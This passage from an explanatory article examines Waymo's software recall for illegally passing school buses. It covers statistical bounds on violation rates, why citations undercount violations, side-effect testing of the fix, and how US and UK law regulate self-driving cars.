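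That statement is damaging to Waymo, but the update may still have reduced the rate of violations. The defect had been on the road for only about two months before the update was complete, and the later period is almost a year. To use invented figures, if there were 20 violations in those two months and 25 over the next eight months of term, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen by about two thirds. The fleet may also have met more buses as it grew. NHTSA's announcement gives no count, so outsiders can't calculate either rate.

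### Whether to keep driving in the meantime

The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

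Waymo's position has some merit. Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers, and some Waymo passengers would otherwise travel with drivers who also pass buses. But we can't tell from the counts of 7,000 and 24 who drives better without knowing how many human drivers and how many Waymos stopped for a loading bus.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stand down when there is proof that its cars are breaking road rules. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he also points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. Waymo might also have been able to set a narrower limit, such as avoiding streets with bus stops when the buses run. The case for some limit became much stronger after 17 November, because violations continued and at least one seems to have had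 a cause that the update did not address.

### How many clean encounters are enough

To check a remedy, an analyst can count how often the updated fleet meets the same situation without repeating the failure. Suppose it meets n loading school buses and passes none of them. If each encounter carries an independent chance p of a violation, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the rate at which a run this clean would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so

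upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

Ten thousand clean encounters therefore show a violation rate below about 3 in 10,000.

Waymo could collect that many fairly quickly. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to Blad. If 2,000 of them involve a loading bus, five weeks of term would be enough. But at a rate of 3 violations in 10,000 encounters, the fleet would still pass about 22 buses illegally in a 36-week school year. Lowering the bound to one violation a year would take 216,000 encounters without a violation, or three school years, so road data have to be combined with simulation and track tests.

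If violations do occur, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 for one violation, 6.3 for two and 10.5 for five. It also rises if the company misses some violations, so an analyst who expects to detect only a quarter of them should use 12/n instead of 3/n.

The encounters also have to resemble the situation in which the failure occurred. Ten thousand encounters with buses on quiet two-lane streets reveal little about how the vehicle will respond to a bus on the far side of a five-lane road. The software has to stay the same throughout, because a new release can change the failure rate, as the August release did.

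A short trial can miss a fairly common failure. In early December the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for a four-hour test with two of its cars. If each car had approached a bus every two minutes, the test would have had 240 encounters, and a clean result would have put the upper bound on the violation rate at 1.25 per cent. Cars that illegally passed one bus in 1,000 would have finished such a test without a violation about 79 per cent of the time. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed the test.

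### Why citations undercount violations

In November 2026 Waymo said it had received no citations since March and had made significant improvements around school buses. Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to see or film the car, report it, and persuade the police to act. Waymo found the first case it attributes to the defect through its own monitoring, and that case brought no citation. Most American schools also close for much of the summer, so few school buses were on the road for many of those weeks.

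The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents. The cars may have driven well there, or the buses may have had fewer cameras.

Waymo is in the best position to calculate a proper rate. It could search its recordings for every stopped school bus and have reviewers check a random sample, including encounters in which the software registered no active signals. In December 2025, NHTSA asked the company how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, and what criteria the car or remote assistance uses to decide that the car may proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The first answer would supply the n in the formula, although the analyst would still have to separate loading buses from parked ones.

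### Testing for new side effects

The school-bus defect was itself a side effect of a software change. Waymo says the features for keeping clear of priority vehicles caused no such trouble until engineers changed the prediction software. Such a defect can appear even when neither part is obviously wrong by itself, so testing only the part that changed isn't enough.

The correction could have side effects of its own, because it weakens a feature that exists for good reasons. These tests are inferred from Waymo's description of the remedy:

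| Situation | Acceptable response | New failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Loading bus ahead, ambulance behind | Makes room without passing the bus | Ignores the ambulance |
| School bus parked with its lights off | Passes slowly | Waits indefinitely |
| Public bus pulling out from a stop | Lets it out | Treats it as a school bus and blocks it |
| Loading bus beyond a median | Follows that state's law | Brakes hard in moving traffic where no stop is required |

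Engineers should also replay every recorded violation with the new software, together with a large sample of ordinary drives. A rise in waiting time or hard braking on the ordinary drives would show that the fix has unwanted side effects. If a release contains several changes, as Waymo's did, engineers should test each one separately where they can. Otherwise they won't know which change helped, or which to withdraw if the cars get worse.

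A rule can also fail when the car loses sight of what the rule depends on. One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A test of whether the car obeys hand signals would miss this unless the signals stopped halfway through the manoeuvre.

### Recalls, tickets and permits

In the United States, federal law covers vehicle safety and the states regulate drivers, as Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution explained to Blad. When software drives, the same manoeuvre can be both a defect under federal law and a traffic offence under state law.

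The federal vehicle safety statute's definition of a defect includes defects in a vehicle's performance, and a recall depends on whether the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Neither test exempts behaviour that the maker intended. Tesla recalled its rolling-stop software even though it had designed the car to behave that way. Waymo had designed its cars to keep clear of priority vehicles, though presumably not to pass loading buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the Santa Monica inquiry, also covers the car's intended behaviour. However, Tesla and Waymo filed their recalls themselves, so these cases do not show how a court would rule if a company argued that its car had driven as designed and that the design was safe.

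A software recall can be useful even after the cars have been updated. Waymo owned all the affected cars and had updated them more than three weeks before it filed, but the filing put its explanation on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check the later violations against. Waymo decided on the recall eight days after Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether it planned to file one. The agency can also penalise a company for failing to answer its questions, by up to $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series of violations.

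Penalties vary by state. Police in Austin and Atlanta cited Waymo for passing buses. In California, regulations approved on 28 April 2026 allow police to cite the company that owns a driverless car for a moving violation (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). The regulations partly implement a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, and *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) describes them as a comprehensive update of the state's rules.

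A ticket is a weak sanction for a large company, but the state also controls permits. The California State Assembly has noted that Cruise lost its permits to operate commercially and to test without a human driver. The freeway ban on Waymo took effect before a remedy was finished.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates the developer. The person in the driving seat of an authorised car is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives itself, while the company behind the car must keep it driving safely and legally. Regulators can order changes, impose fines, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. This suits behavioural failures because an order to change the software applies to every car that would repeat the offence. But the authorisation system was not operating in 2026, because the safety principles it depends on are not due to go before Parliament until 2027. Until then,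 a safety driver in an ordinary trial car can still be prosecuted for the way it drives.
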